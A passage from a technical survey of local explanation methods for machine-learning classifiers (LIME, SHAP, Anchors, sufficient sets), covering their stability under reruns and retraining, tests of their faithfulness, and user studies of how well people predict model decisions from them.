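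In a second study, people compared pairs of explanations and said which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. When they saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP two thirds of the time, but that is not evidence that its explanations were right.

Methods can disagree about the same model without any of them being unstable. A gradient measures the effect of a very small change to a feature, while SHAP measures the effect of replacing it altogether. Schuster and Boge therefore compare methods only if they have the same explanatory goal. They add that several methods can agree and still give a wrong explanation.

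*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains the model itself so that different explanation methods agree more about it. This could be useful if the resulting model is simpler. But it changes the model being explained and provides no evidence about which method was right about the original.

### Retraining the model

Whether an explanation should stay the same after retraining depends on how much of the model's behaviour stays the same. Suppose the lender retrains its classifier, and the four features now add 5, 3, 3 and 2 points, with a cut-off of 6. All 16 possible applications get the same decisions as before, so the minimal sufficient sets and the Shapley values for the approval stay the same, as they should. The Shapley values for the score change from 3, 2, 2 and 1 to 5, 3, 3 and 2, which is also correct because the points changed.

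Real retraining usually changes some decisions too. Patel trained a second forest on binned ages, and it was almost as accurate as the first. SHAP's and LIME's attributions for age both moved about twice as far as they had when the original forest received ages in five bands. The model and the data changed together, so the experiment can't show how much of the movement came from retraining alone.

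The differences can be much larger among image networks. The few pixels that were enough for one network were rarely enough for another that differed only in its random starting point. This does not matter to an applicant refused by a particular model, who only needs to know how that model reached its decision, but it is a serious problem for a scientist trying to learn which features of a scan indicate a disease. An explanation that changes with the random starting point probably describes a quirk of one network, so the scientist should train several networks and keep only the features that their explanations share.

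### Many sufficient sets for one decision

The deletion loop returned a different pair of features for the loan applicant when it went through the application in the opposite order. This could look like instability to the applicant, and a lender could also abuse it. For example, a lender that preferred not to mention income could always report "no defaults and long employment".

But the two answers don't contradict each other, because two sufficient sets can both be exactly right. By contrast, if one LIME run gives income a coefficient of 0.4 and another gives it 0.6, at least one of them differs from the value LIME would converge to with more samples. The model and the application determine the full list of four sets, so only the choice of which set to report varies between runs. For strict sets, then, having several answers is a property of the decision, and a method that always returned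 the same set would be more stable but no more informative.

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) make this argument for images in *One Explanation is Not Enough*. They divided each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs into 49 patches and searched for minimal groups of patches that kept at least 90% of a network's confidence in its label. For 80% of the photographs, they found a group of ten patches or fewer. In one picture of a goldfinch, the network could confidently and correctly label the bird from any of three different regions, but two popular heatmap methods highlighted only part of this evidence.

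It is less clear how common such pictures are. Shitole and colleagues report an average of about two groups per photograph if the groups may not overlap, and about five if they may share one patch. But in their breakdown, even the most thorough search found only one group for 79% of the photographs and two for 15% when no overlap was allowed, which would put the average nearer 1.2. With one shared patch allowed, 59% still had only one group. The search could have missed some groups, so the true numbers may be higher, but on this evidence most photographs have one main sufficient region and a minority have several.

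Different sets are not always independent reasons for the decision, either. Three of the loan applicant's four sets include income, so one can choose at most two sets that share no features.

The defence is also weaker when a method only estimates whether a set is sufficient. With the probabilities used earlier, income alone leads to approval 87.5% of the time. If the required share is 87%, an estimate from a sample can easily fall below it, so income alone would count as sufficient in one run and not in the next. This is real instability, and it can easily be distinguished from multiplicity by using one large sample to test every set that any run returned. If all the sets pass, the decision has several sufficient sets. If some fail, the earlier runs were too noisy.

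Listing every minimal set removes the arbitrary choice, and for strict sets the list fully describes what guarantees the decision. But the list can be far too long to read. Shitole and colleagues instead pick up to three sets of image patches that overlap as little as possible, and graph how the confidence drops as patches are removed from each. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports that these graphs raised people's accuracy at predicting how a network would respond to partly covered images from 57% to 86%, so the extra sets did carry information about the network. A shorter alternative is to list the relevant and necessary features, which don't depend on the order of a search.

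### Sufficient sets along a path

A sufficient set can also change substantially when the user asks for a slightly shorter one. In *Towards Better Model Understanding with Path-Sufficient Explanations*, Luss and Dhurandhar (2021) found this with CEM-PP, an earlier method that looks for a small part of the input that keeps the label. When they asked for shorter and shorter explanations of face photographs, only 48% to 62% of the features at each step had also been in the previous explanation, and the new explanation was sometimes longer.

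The PSEM method starts from the whole input and produces a sequence of explanations. Each one must keep the classifier's label, use only parts of the input included in the previous one, and stay close to that previous explanation. The user can stop at any point in the sequence, and the longer explanations show what the shortest one left out.

In one example, a model rates a person with several credit accounts as a good borrower. The person's oldest account is 207 months old. CEM-PP reduces this to 1.1 months without changing the rating, which is unrealistic for someone with several accounts. PSEM goes through 192, 175, 171 and 166 months before it drops to 11. PSEM penalises large steps but doesn't forbid them, so a "smooth" path can still contain a jump like the one from 166 to 11.

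Luss and Dhurandhar report that PSEM keeps the label and reuses earlier features 100% of the time, but this follows from the definition. Their test of LIME is a better comparison: when they kept only the features that LIME selected, the label of the face photographs stayed the same in 52% of cases for the longest explanations and 27% for the shortest. PSEM's path makes explanations of different lengths consistent, but it doesn't ensure that a second run, a slightly changed input or a retrained model would produce the same path. The deletion loop also gives a nested sequence, without any special training or penalty.

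### Certified stability

Running a method many times can suggest that an explanation is stable, but a change that nobody tried may still alter it. A certificate is a proof that changes up to a certain size never alter the explanation, or rarely do.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify single pixels of an attribution map. They make many copies of an image with random noise added, compute the attributions for each copy, and mark every pixel as either in the top K% or not. A pixel that gets the same mark in more than a share τ of the copies receives a certificate. The others are left undecided. The mark of a certified pixel then holds for every change to the image smaller than

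R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ)

where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The method estimates the shares from samples, so this is a guarantee with high confidence.

With σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, for example, R is about 0.1. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a single value could change by almost a tenth, but an even change across a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels could be only about 0.00026 per value, far less than one step of brightness on an ordinary screen. The guarantee applies to the map produced from the noisy copies, not to the original attributions. Among 12 attribution methods on five image networks, Anani and colleagues found the best balance of stability, localisation and faithfulness with RISE and with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the network's output backwards through its layers. They measured faithfulness separately because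 a map that always marked the centre of the image would get a certificate for every pixel.

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, certify something closer to sufficiency. They keep the features that an attribution ranks highest, mask the rest, and check whether the label stays the same when some of the masked features are revealed. In one picture, the patches that LIME selected were enough for a network to recognise a loggerhead sea turtle, but revealing three more patches changed the network's label to coral reef.

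An explanation is "hard stable" at radius r if adding up to r features never changes the label. Its "stability rate" at that radius is the share of these additions, including adding nothing, that leave the label unchanged. In the loan example, each of the four minimal pairs has a stability rate of 1 at every radius. Income alone leads to a refusal when everything else is masked, but adding any other feature changes the decision to an approval. Its stability rate at radius 1 is therefore 1/4, because adding nothing is the only one of the four possibilities that keeps the refusal.

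Random sampling can estimate the rate for any model and any number of features. About 185 runs are enough to get within 0.1 of the true rate with 95% confidence. If 29 random additions all keep the label, then with 95% confidence, at most 10% of additions would change it. Jin and colleagues call this a certificate of hard stability, but some additions could still change the label.

Older certificates did rule this out, but they required replacing the classifier with a smoothed version that averages its outputs over randomly masked inputs. The guarantee holds for the smoothed classifier, which is usually less accurate, and it tends to cover only a few added features. Jin and colleagues recommend mild smoothing at most. If each feature stays visible with probability λ, the gap between 1 and their lower limit on the stability rate is multiplied by λ, so a limit of 0.8 becomes 0.9 when λ is 1/2.

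Strict sufficient sets give the strongest guarantees about the original classifier. *FAME* (2026) makes them more practical for neural networks by limiting how far the features outside the set can move from their actual values. Within that range, no change to those features can alter the decision. The guarantee does not cover the choice of set, so a search on a slightly different input may return a different, equally valid set.

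## Faithfulness: whether the explanation is true of the model

An explanation that stays the same on every run can still be wrong. Whether it is true of the model is harder to determine, because an explanation can mean several things. Suppose the explanation for the loan applicant's approval is steady income. This might mean that the lender also approves certain other applications with a steady income, or that it would have refused this applicant without one. Or it might describe the calculation itself, in which income adds 3 points.

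### Outputs, changes and calculations

Claims about the model's outputs on particular inputs are the easiest to check, since anyone with access to the model can run it on those inputs. A strict sufficient set is a claim about the model's output on every input that matches the set, and a threshold explanation is a claim about its output on a single masked input. LIME and SHAP numbers summarize the model's outputs. A Shapley value is true if the software calculated it accurately, but nobody can recover the separate outputs from it.

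People more often want to know what would change the output, but a strict sufficient set shows only which changes would not. The loan applicant's case showed that losing the income would not necessarily have led to a refusal, even when income belongs to a sufficient set or has a high Shapley value.

None of these explanations can show how the model computes its decisions. The lender could replace its points with a table that lists the decision for each of the 16 possible applications. The LIME coefficients, Shapley values and sufficient sets for the decision would stay the same, even though the program would no longer add up points. Schuster and Boge warn that explanations derived from a model's outputs may reflect correlations in the data or side effects of the method. They contrast such explanations with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of a network do.

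| Explanation | Outputs on stated inputs | What would change the output | How the model computes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | A summary, as good as the fit | Sometimes, for small changes | No |
| SHAP | A summary | Not in general | No |
| Strict sufficient set | Yes, for every matching input | Only which changes make no difference | No |
| Threshold explanation | Yes, for one masked input | No | No |

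LIME's simple local model can match a classifier's outputs closely and still be wrong about how the classifier reaches them. *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (Potyka, Yin and Toni, 2022) describes a credit model that has learned to give everyone in one ethnic group a low score. If most of that group also have low incomes, a local model can match the outputs using income alone, and the explanation then hides the bias. People can also deliberately build models for which LIME and SHAP give misleading explanations.

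### An impossibility theorem for SHAP

Researchers use Shapley values to predict the effect of changing a feature. In one analysis of cancer trials, they inferred that eligibility criteria with values near zero had no effect on patients' survival. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) cite this case in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* and prove that such inferences can fail to improve on guessing.

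Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A complete (or efficient) method gives attributions that add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output on the baseline. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

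A lender that looks only at income shows how the proof works. The applicant earns 60,000, and the baseline person earns 20,000.

| Income | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 (baseline) | 4 | 4 |
| 55,000 | 5 | 7 |
| 60,000 (applicant) | 6 | 6 |
| 65,000 | 7 | 5 |

Income is the only feature, so by completeness its attribution is 6 − 4 = 2 in both models. A pay rise to 65,000 helps the applicant under model A but hurts them under model B, and someone who sees only the attribution cannot tell which model the lender uses.

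The same trick works for any behaviour near the input and any attribution. One keeps the behaviour near the input and bends the model elsewhere until the difference from the baseline comes out right. This requires two assumptions:

- Some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about, so there is room to bend the model.
- The possible models include functions made of straight pieces joined together. Ordinary neural networks can represent these.

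Now suppose a user tries to tell two behaviours apart, such as "rises with income" and "falls with income", from the attribution alone. Specificity is the lowest probability, over all models with the first behaviour, that the user recognises it. Sensitivity is the same for the other behaviour. The theorem states that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin flip already achieves 1/2 + 1/2.

This result is a worst case over all possible models, and training might rarely produce the models that cause it, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average cases. For a family of very simple curves with a random coefficient, they proved that the sign of the attribution disagrees with the slope at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attributions could show which direction to move a feature, or whether the output was unusually sensitive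 to it. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method performed at about chance. Each image test was about a single pixel, which probably made these tests unusually hard.

The theorem does not cover linear models, whose attributions do reveal the direction. It also does not cover small enough changes to the input, for which the gradient is reliable because it is the model's slope at that input. Potyka and colleagues prove a related result for smooth models with continuous features: any attribution method whose signs are right near the input must agree in sign with the gradient. Those signs can be wrong farther away. One of their classifiers detects readings far from zero in either direction. Its output falls from about 0.56 at −0.5 to 0.5 at 0, then rises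 to about 0.73 at 1, so neither sign is right over the whole range.

The theorem doesn't apply to LIME because LIME is not complete, but that doesn't guarantee that LIME works. The theorem as stated also doesn't cover features with only two values, but the identical Shapley values for OR and AND show that the ambiguity can occur there too.

The most direct escape is to change the feature and run the model again. With n random changes, Bilodeau and colleagues can detect that a feature matters with a probability of at least

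1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where ε is the smallest change in output worth detecting, δ is how far the feature may move, and L is the steepest slope the model can have. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs give a probability of 92%. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together, and ten pixels need about 20,000 runs.

So the theorem doesn't make SHAP values false. The 2 in the example is a correct statement about two outputs, but advice about a pay rise doesn't follow from it.

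### Maps that look the same for an untrained network

A cruder test checks whether an explanation depends at all on what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed it in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) for saliency maps, which colour each pixel of an image by its attribution. One version replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers. Another trains a network on images with randomly assigned labels. Neither network has learned anything useful about what the images show, so a faithful map should differ from the map for the properly trained network.

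*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) recounts that some attribution methods still produced acceptable-looking maps for networks with random weights or labels. A method that mostly traces the outlines in a photograph would produce such maps, and they would look convincing to a person.

Failing the test is strong evidence against a method, but passing it proves little, since a wrong map can also change with the weights. The test is mainly for methods that use gradients, because LIME, Kernel SHAP and sufficient sets work from the model's outputs and will normally change when random weights change those outputs.

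### Exact checks of Anchors and LIME

If a solver can handle the model, it can check exactly whether a set of features is sufficient. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, did this for boosted trees on five datasets. For each distinct input, they took the set of features that Anchors or LIME returned and had the solver search for a counterexample. LIME requires the number of features as an input, so they set it to the size of a minimal sufficient set. The table shows how often the solver found a counterexample.

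| Dataset | Inputs | Anchors | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 5,579 | 80.5% | 61.3% |
| Online loans | 4,414 | 3.0% | 24.0% |
| Reoffending, North Carolina | 3,696 | 99.4% | 94.1% |
| Reoffending, COMPAS | 778 | 84.4% | 71.9% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 99.7% | 85.3% |

The sets from Anchors were mostly too short. On the German credit data, they averaged 2.2 features before the solver repaired or trimmed them and 9.0 after. On the online loan data, where Anchors did well, the average only rose from 1.3 to 1.4.

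Anchors does not guarantee that its rules hold without exception. By default, it aims for a rule that holds for 95% of altered inputs, and a single exception makes such a rule fail this check. Some exceptions are ordinary inputs. For a pit viper that the model classified as a reptile, Anchors gave the rule "no hair, no milk, no teeth, no fins". A toad in the same dataset satisfies the rule, but the model classifies it as an amphibian.

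*Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) comes closer to judging Anchors by its own standard, because it measures how often the rules hold instead of looking for one exception. It reports that Anchors failed to give precise and short rules for decision trees, whether the samples followed the training data or were drawn uniformly from all possible inputs. The rules often included features that the tree had not checked in reaching its decision.

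### Guarantees about inputs that never occur

Many of the solver's counterexamples may be inputs that no one will ever see, such as an unmarried husband. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, measured how much such inputs affect the results of the exact check. They extracted rules that had no exceptions in the training data, such as "if the person is a husband, the person is married". The rules were about 99% accurate on test data. They then repeated the check, ignoring every counterexample that broke a rule. The table gives the share of explanations that passed before and after this change.

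| Method | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Neural networks with two-valued weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 24% → 74% | 14% → 73% | 7% → 70% |
| LIME | 6% → 31% | 38% → 61% | 8% → 48% |
| SHAP | 49% → 92% | 73% → 94% | 59% → 95% |

Most of Anchors' failures therefore depended on combinations of values that there was no reason to expect from the data. More than a quarter of its explanations still failed, which is a lot for a method whose rules look like guarantees. SHAP's lead is less impressive than it seems, because Yu and colleagues counted every feature whose sign supported the decision. Large sets are more likely to be sufficient, and most of the sets that passed contained unnecessary features.

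Excluding impossible inputs also changed the strict explanations. For the neural networks on the census data, the smallest sufficient sets shrank from 7.5 features to 3.0 on average. The smallest contrastive sets grew from 1.4 to 2.15, because changing one feature often produces an impossible person, so a realistic change has to alter another feature as well. The guarantee now depends on the rules being correct, and a rule without exceptions in the training data may have some among next year's applicants.

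### The baseline and unfamiliar inputs

A threshold explanation has a different weakness, because its truth depends on what replaces the masked features. With an all-absent baseline, the loan applicant has four minimal sets, each a pair. Suppose masking instead fills in the values of a typical applicant, who has a clean record (no defaults) but none of the other features. Income alone now scores 3 + 2 = 5 and employment alone scores 2 + 2 = 4, so each is a minimal set by itself. The clean record is still worth 2 points, but it no longer appears in any minimal set because the baseline already supplies it. If the baseline also has a steady income, the empty set is enough. Each of these explanations is true relative to its baseline, so the reader needs to know which baseline was used.

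For images and text, the replacement may also be unlike anything in the training data. Jethani and colleagues point out that there is then no reason to expect any particular output. A score may fall after masking because the model lost information or because grey patches disrupt its prediction. A score that stays high is also ambiguous, as it was for the networks that classified images from 5% of the pixels.

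Both families of explanation have this problem. LIME and SHAP run the model on masked or recombined inputs, and so do threshold explanations. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) notes that the Anchors software can also generate samples from outside the distribution of the data. *GANchors* (2019) identifies the same problem in the altered images Anchors uses, and proposes creating more realistic ones with a generative model. The explanation then depends on the generative model as well. If that model always adds whiskers around a visible cat's nose, the nose may look sufficient even though the classifier needs the whiskers.

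### The retraining test

Hooker and colleagues (2019) tried to separate lost information from strangeness in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their test has four steps:

1. Use an attribution method to rank the pixels of every image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked share of the pixels with an uninformative value.
3. Train a new network on the altered images.
4. Measure its accuracy on altered test images.

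The new network was trained on images with blanked-out pixels, so a fall in accuracy should mean that the missing pixels carried information. The importance estimates from many gradient-based methods were often no better than a random ranking, even though their maps had looked sensible.

One problem with the test is that it examines a new network instead of the one that made the decision. Suppose, as before, that the applicants with a steady income are exactly those with long employment. A classifier retrained without income can use employment instead and lose no accuracy. Income would then look unimportant even though the original lender gave it the most points. Retraining for every method also takes a lot of computation.

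A more surprising problem is that the locations of the missing pixels can reveal the label. Jethani and colleagues demonstrated this in 2021 with L2X, a method that trains one network to select features and another to predict the label from them. When the first network selected only one pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, the second still identified the digit with 96% accuracy. The value of one pixel can't contain that much information about a digit. The first network had classified the digit from the whole image and encoded it in the position of the selected pixel. They also prove that one selected feature is enough for such a code whenever the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes.

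Training the two networks together can also hide a feature that determines which other features matter. In one medical example, a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more useful for predicting a patient's death. The selecting network can use the troponin result to choose the more useful image and pass on only that image. The explanation then omits the blood test, although it mattered for every patient.

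*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) defines two measures that help describe the fault. Sufficiency is how often inputs that satisfy an explanation get the same prediction, which for Anchors is the rule's precision. Consistency is how often inputs that receive the same explanation get the same prediction. A code made of single pixels has high consistency, because each pixel goes with one digit, but poor sufficiency, because many other digits have the same value at that pixel.

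### Evaluators trained on random masks

To prevent such codes from working, Jethani and colleagues introduced EVAL-X, which trains a single network on inputs with randomly chosen features masked and then uses it to evaluate every explanation. During training, the positions of the masked features carry no information about the label, so the network cannot learn a code from them. Because it is trained on masked inputs, they are also less unlike its training data.

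EVAL-X can still give a high score to an explanation unrelated to the model's reasoning, because it measures what the words reveal about the label rather than how the model used them. A word like "superb" predicts a positive review whether or not the model relied on it. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) built explanations by picking words statistically typical of the model's predicted label, without looking at how the model used any word. With ten words per film review, the evaluator identified the label 83.7% of the time, high enough for the explanations to escape detection.

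Ordinary attributions can also leak information. *Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024) tested them on artificial logic problems. KernelSHAP and integrated gradients rarely hid information in the low-scored inputs on the simple problems, but the masks made from the scores did so consistently on the more complicated ones.

Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, describe another kind of leak caused by omitting the evidence against a class. Suppose a model gives a patient a 55% chance of returning to hospital, based on a note that includes "denies chest pain". An explanation that highlights "chest pain" but leaves out "denies" might make the chance look like 80%. A threshold explanation can mislead in the same way if it masks the evidence against the decision.

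They measured the effect on heart recordings, retinal photographs and hospital notes. When attribution methods such as SHAP and LIME explained the true label, the highest-ranked features often predicted it better than all the features together. Error in the evaluating network could account for some of this difference, but leakage was probably the main cause, because the difference was much smaller for methods that by design can't leak the label. When the methods explained the model's predicted label instead, as they usually do in practice, the results were mixed. Methods that take all the classes into account did better on average on the recordings and photographs, while LIME and a variant of SHAP did slightly better on the notes.

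### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores

ERASER, a 2020 benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, popularised two simpler measures that use the original model. For a model f, an input x and a set of words S, they are:

sufficiency = f(x) − f(only S kept)

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(S removed)

A low sufficiency score is good, because the chosen words alone then produce almost the full output. A high comprehensiveness score is good, because it means that the output falls without them. Suppose a classifier gives a probability of 0.90 that the review "a warm, funny and beautifully acted film" is positive, and that these are its outputs on the shortened texts:

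| Words in the explanation | Output with only these | Sufficiency | Output without these | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| funny | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| warm, funny, beautifully acted | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

"Funny" is nearly enough by itself, but the other compliments can replace it, so its comprehensiveness is low.

A threshold explanation passes the sufficiency test by construction. If the search required an output of at least 0.85, the sufficiency score can't exceed 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, provided the benchmark masks words the same way the search did. A good score therefore shows only that the search met its threshold. A strict sufficient set guarantees the label but not the exact output, so with a decision cut-off of 0.5, its score could be as high as 0.40.

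Minimal sufficient sets often score badly on comprehensiveness because they leave out evidence that isn't needed for sufficiency. For example, the loan applicant's income and savings are a minimal sufficient set but not a contrastive one. Comparing methods on sufficiency alone therefore favours those that search for sufficient sets, so a fair comparison should report both scores.

Evaluators usually score an attribution by turning it into sets of its top-ranked features, which puts rankings at a disadvantage. *Don't be fooled* gives an example in which one feature predicts the label almost perfectly by itself, while two others predict it perfectly together but poorly apart. The best single feature is not in the best pair, so no ranking can give the best set at both sizes. A method that searches for sets can choose the set for each size separately.

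Both measures also have the problem of unfamiliar inputs. If a classifier output 0.5 whenever any words were missing, every explanation of the review above would have a sufficiency of 0.40 and a comprehensiveness of 0.40, even one made of random words. The scores would measure only how the classifier responds to missing words.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

All these tests are limited because there is usually no known correct explanation to compare with. In 2025, Schuster and Boge still described this as a fundamental difficulty and noted that the field had no generally agreed definition of explainability. They also described a trade-off between faithfulness and readability, since the most faithful account of a network would be a complete description that nobody could follow, and any readable explanation leaves something out. Strict sufficient sets achieve brevity differently from attributions,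 by giving information that is exactly true but very limited.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A complete ranking orders every pair of features. The computer-checked proof starts from the fact that many equally good models can rely on different features.

For example, when applicants' income and employment always go together, one training run might give 3 points for income and 2 for employment, and another might give 2 for income and 3 for employment. Every real applicant gets the same score from both models. A faithful ranking puts income first for one model and employment first for the other, so it changes with retraining, and a ranking that never changes is wrong about one of the models. Calling the two features equal avoids both problems but leaves the ranking incomplete.

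Strict sufficient sets have the same difficulty if they must hold for every conceivable application. Income and savings are enough for approval under one model, with 4 points, but not under the other, with 3. If the guarantee covers only applicants who have both income and employment or neither, as in the approach of Yu and colleagues, then income alone and employment alone are the minimal sets for both models. The explanation is true of both models and remains true after retraining, but it no longer shows which of the two features a particular model weights more heavily.

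## What people can do with each kind of explanation

A reader who learns that a steady income and no defaults were enough for the loan can predict that the lender will approve anyone else who has both. This covers 4 of the 16 possible applications. The reader learns nothing about the other 12, five of which the lender also approves.

LIME's numbers apply to all 16 combinations of features, but the reader has to know how to use them. For example, the equally weighted fit to the decision has coefficients of 5/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8 and a constant of −3/16. A reader who adds the constant to the coefficients of the features present, and predicts approval whenever the total is at least 1/2, will be right every time. But explanations usually leave out the constant, and then the reader has to guess what total is enough for approval. Shapley values are also incomplete. They are the same for cut-offs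 of 4 and 5, so a reader can't tell from them whether an applicant with only income and savings, who scores 4, gets the loan.

People can use a sufficient set to safely predict a classifier's decisions on a few inputs, but people given attributions are tempted to predict its decisions on all inputs. Researchers usually test these predictions with forward simulation, in which people study some explained decisions and then predict the classifier's decisions on new inputs. In counterfactual simulation, people predict its decision on an altered version of an input they have already seen.

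### Predicting a model's decisions from anchors or LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, tested 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. The students predicted the outputs of models for income and reoffending, and of a model that answers questions about photographs. They did this first without explanations, then after seeing one or two. Each student used LIME for one of the two tabular datasets and anchors for the other. They were to answer only when very confident and otherwise choose "I don't know".

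In the table, the last column multiplies the first two, so it gives the approximate share of all questions that people got right.

| Task | Answered (LIME / anchors) | Right when answered | Right out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, one explanation | 89% / 43% | 68% / 100% | 61% / 43% |
| Income, two explanations | 79% / 62% | 90% / 87% | 71% / 54% |
| Reoffending, one explanation | 55% / 25% | 98% / 98% | 54% / 24% |
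| Reoffending, two explanations | 63% / 45% | 73% / 96% | 46% / 43% |
| First photograph | 72% / 32% | 58% / 93% | 41% / 30% |
| Second photograph | 54% / 27% | 76% / 99% | 41% / 27% |

People could mostly tell when they didn't know the answer with anchors, but their confidence with LIME didn't reliably indicate whether they were right. On the first photograph, LIME raised the share of questions they answered from 40% to 72%, but their answers were correct slightly less often than with no explanation. People also used anchors faster, taking 4 to 19 seconds per prediction, compared with 9 to 38 for LIME.

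Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that anchors give people a more precise understanding with less effort. This conclusion is fair if wrong predictions have serious consequences. But LIME users gave more right answers in all six comparisons, simply because they attempted more questions, and in most of the comparisons they also gave far more wrong answers.

LIME can mislead readers about how a word affects other sentences. In "This movie is not bad", it gives "not" a positive weight, and a reader could easily assume that "not" is also positive in "not good". The anchor "not, bad" avoids this problem because it plainly doesn't apply to "not good". Near a decision boundary, however, anchors can be too specific. The income model gave one man a 57% chance of a high salary, and his anchor needed nine conditions, so it would help explain predictions for hardly anyone else. Ribeiro and colleagues concede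 that LIME may be preferable in such cases.

The advantage of anchors mostly disappeared when people had to answer every question. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, collected 2,166 predictions from 32 undergraduates who had all taken a course in computer science or statistics. In the forward test, the students studied 16 examples and predicted the model's output for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. The explanations and test questions concerned different inputs, so the explanations could not reveal the answers. The model was wrong on half the inputs, so guessing the true label didn't help.

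Besides LIME and Anchors, Hase and Bansal tested three methods of their own. One shows the most similar stored example (a "prototype"), one shows a series of edits that ends in a different decision, and one combines the other four methods. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The first two columns and the last two group the same answers in different ways.

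| Method | Income records | Film reviews | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchors | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +1.7 ± 10.1 | +3.7 ± 9.7 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Edits | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −1.9 ± 13.3 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| All combined | +0.3 ± 10.3 | +3.8 ± 11.1 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

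Only two of the 20 results are statistically significant: LIME on income records and prototypes in the counterfactual test. Chance alone would produce one in 20, so I wouldn't rely on either.

 The intervals for LIME and Anchors also overlap so much that the study can't rank the two.

The two studies don't really contradict each other. An anchor gives no information about inputs it doesn't cover, and Hase and Bansal's students had to answer questions about those inputs too. In one counterfactual question, the anchor for a positive review was the single word "bittersweet". The altered review replaced that word with "teary", so the anchor no longer applied and didn't help students predict the new output. LIME did no better. It gave five words tiny weights on top of a baseline of 0.91, so students couldn't have predicted from those weights that changing three of the words would flip the label.

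The 2022 paper *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* replaced the people with a trained program and found the same order. After 16 training examples, the program was right 94.2% of the time with LIME, 89.2% with Anchors and 82.3% with neither. Unlike the students in the forward test, it received an explanation for the same input whose output it had to predict, and LIME's weights can nearly reveal that output.

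### Rules, weights and correctness in 2026

A much larger experiment supports the view that neither format is always better. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) had 340 people use weights, a decision tree, or a random alternation of the two to predict a neural network's decisions about wines or mushrooms. These explanations described the whole model rather than single decisions, so the results apply only indirectly to LIME and sufficient sets.

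For mushrooms, where the relationships are less linear, people who could see the tree were right 78.7% of the time, compared with 65.6% for those who could see the weights. For wine, people working from memory did better with the weights (72.3%) than with the tree (63.9%). The tree helped much more when it was on the screen, which suggests that rules are easy to read but hard to remember. This qualifies the 2018 finding that rules take less effort, and may help explain Anchors' weak result in Hase and Bansal's forward test, where students couldn't look back at the examples.

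Rawshan and colleagues also asked people to change the network's decision by changing one attribute. For wine, they succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with rules. For mushrooms, the two success rates did not differ significantly. People evidently find it easier to know what a model does with an input than to know how to change the result.

Unlike these studies, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) deliberately varied how faithful the explanations were, using an invented classifier. Each of 200 participants saw wavy lines in which a hidden peak meant class A and a hidden valley meant class B. A heatmap either marked the decisive stretch exactly or was shifted to cover only part of it. After 20 practice questions with feedback, participants predicted 20 more labels without feedback, where guessing would be right half the time.

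| Overlap with the decisive stretch | Average accuracy | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Faithfulness clearly mattered, since nobody in the two groups with the least faithful heatmaps scored above 75%. The difference between the 100% and 85% faithfulness groups was inconclusive. But many people who saw a perfectly faithful heatmap still scored near chance, perhaps because it showed them where to look but not what to look for, though the reason is unclear. A sufficient set would have the same limitation here, because the marked stretch determined the label by itself and so the same picture could serve as either kind of explanation.

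### Judging images from heatmaps and regions

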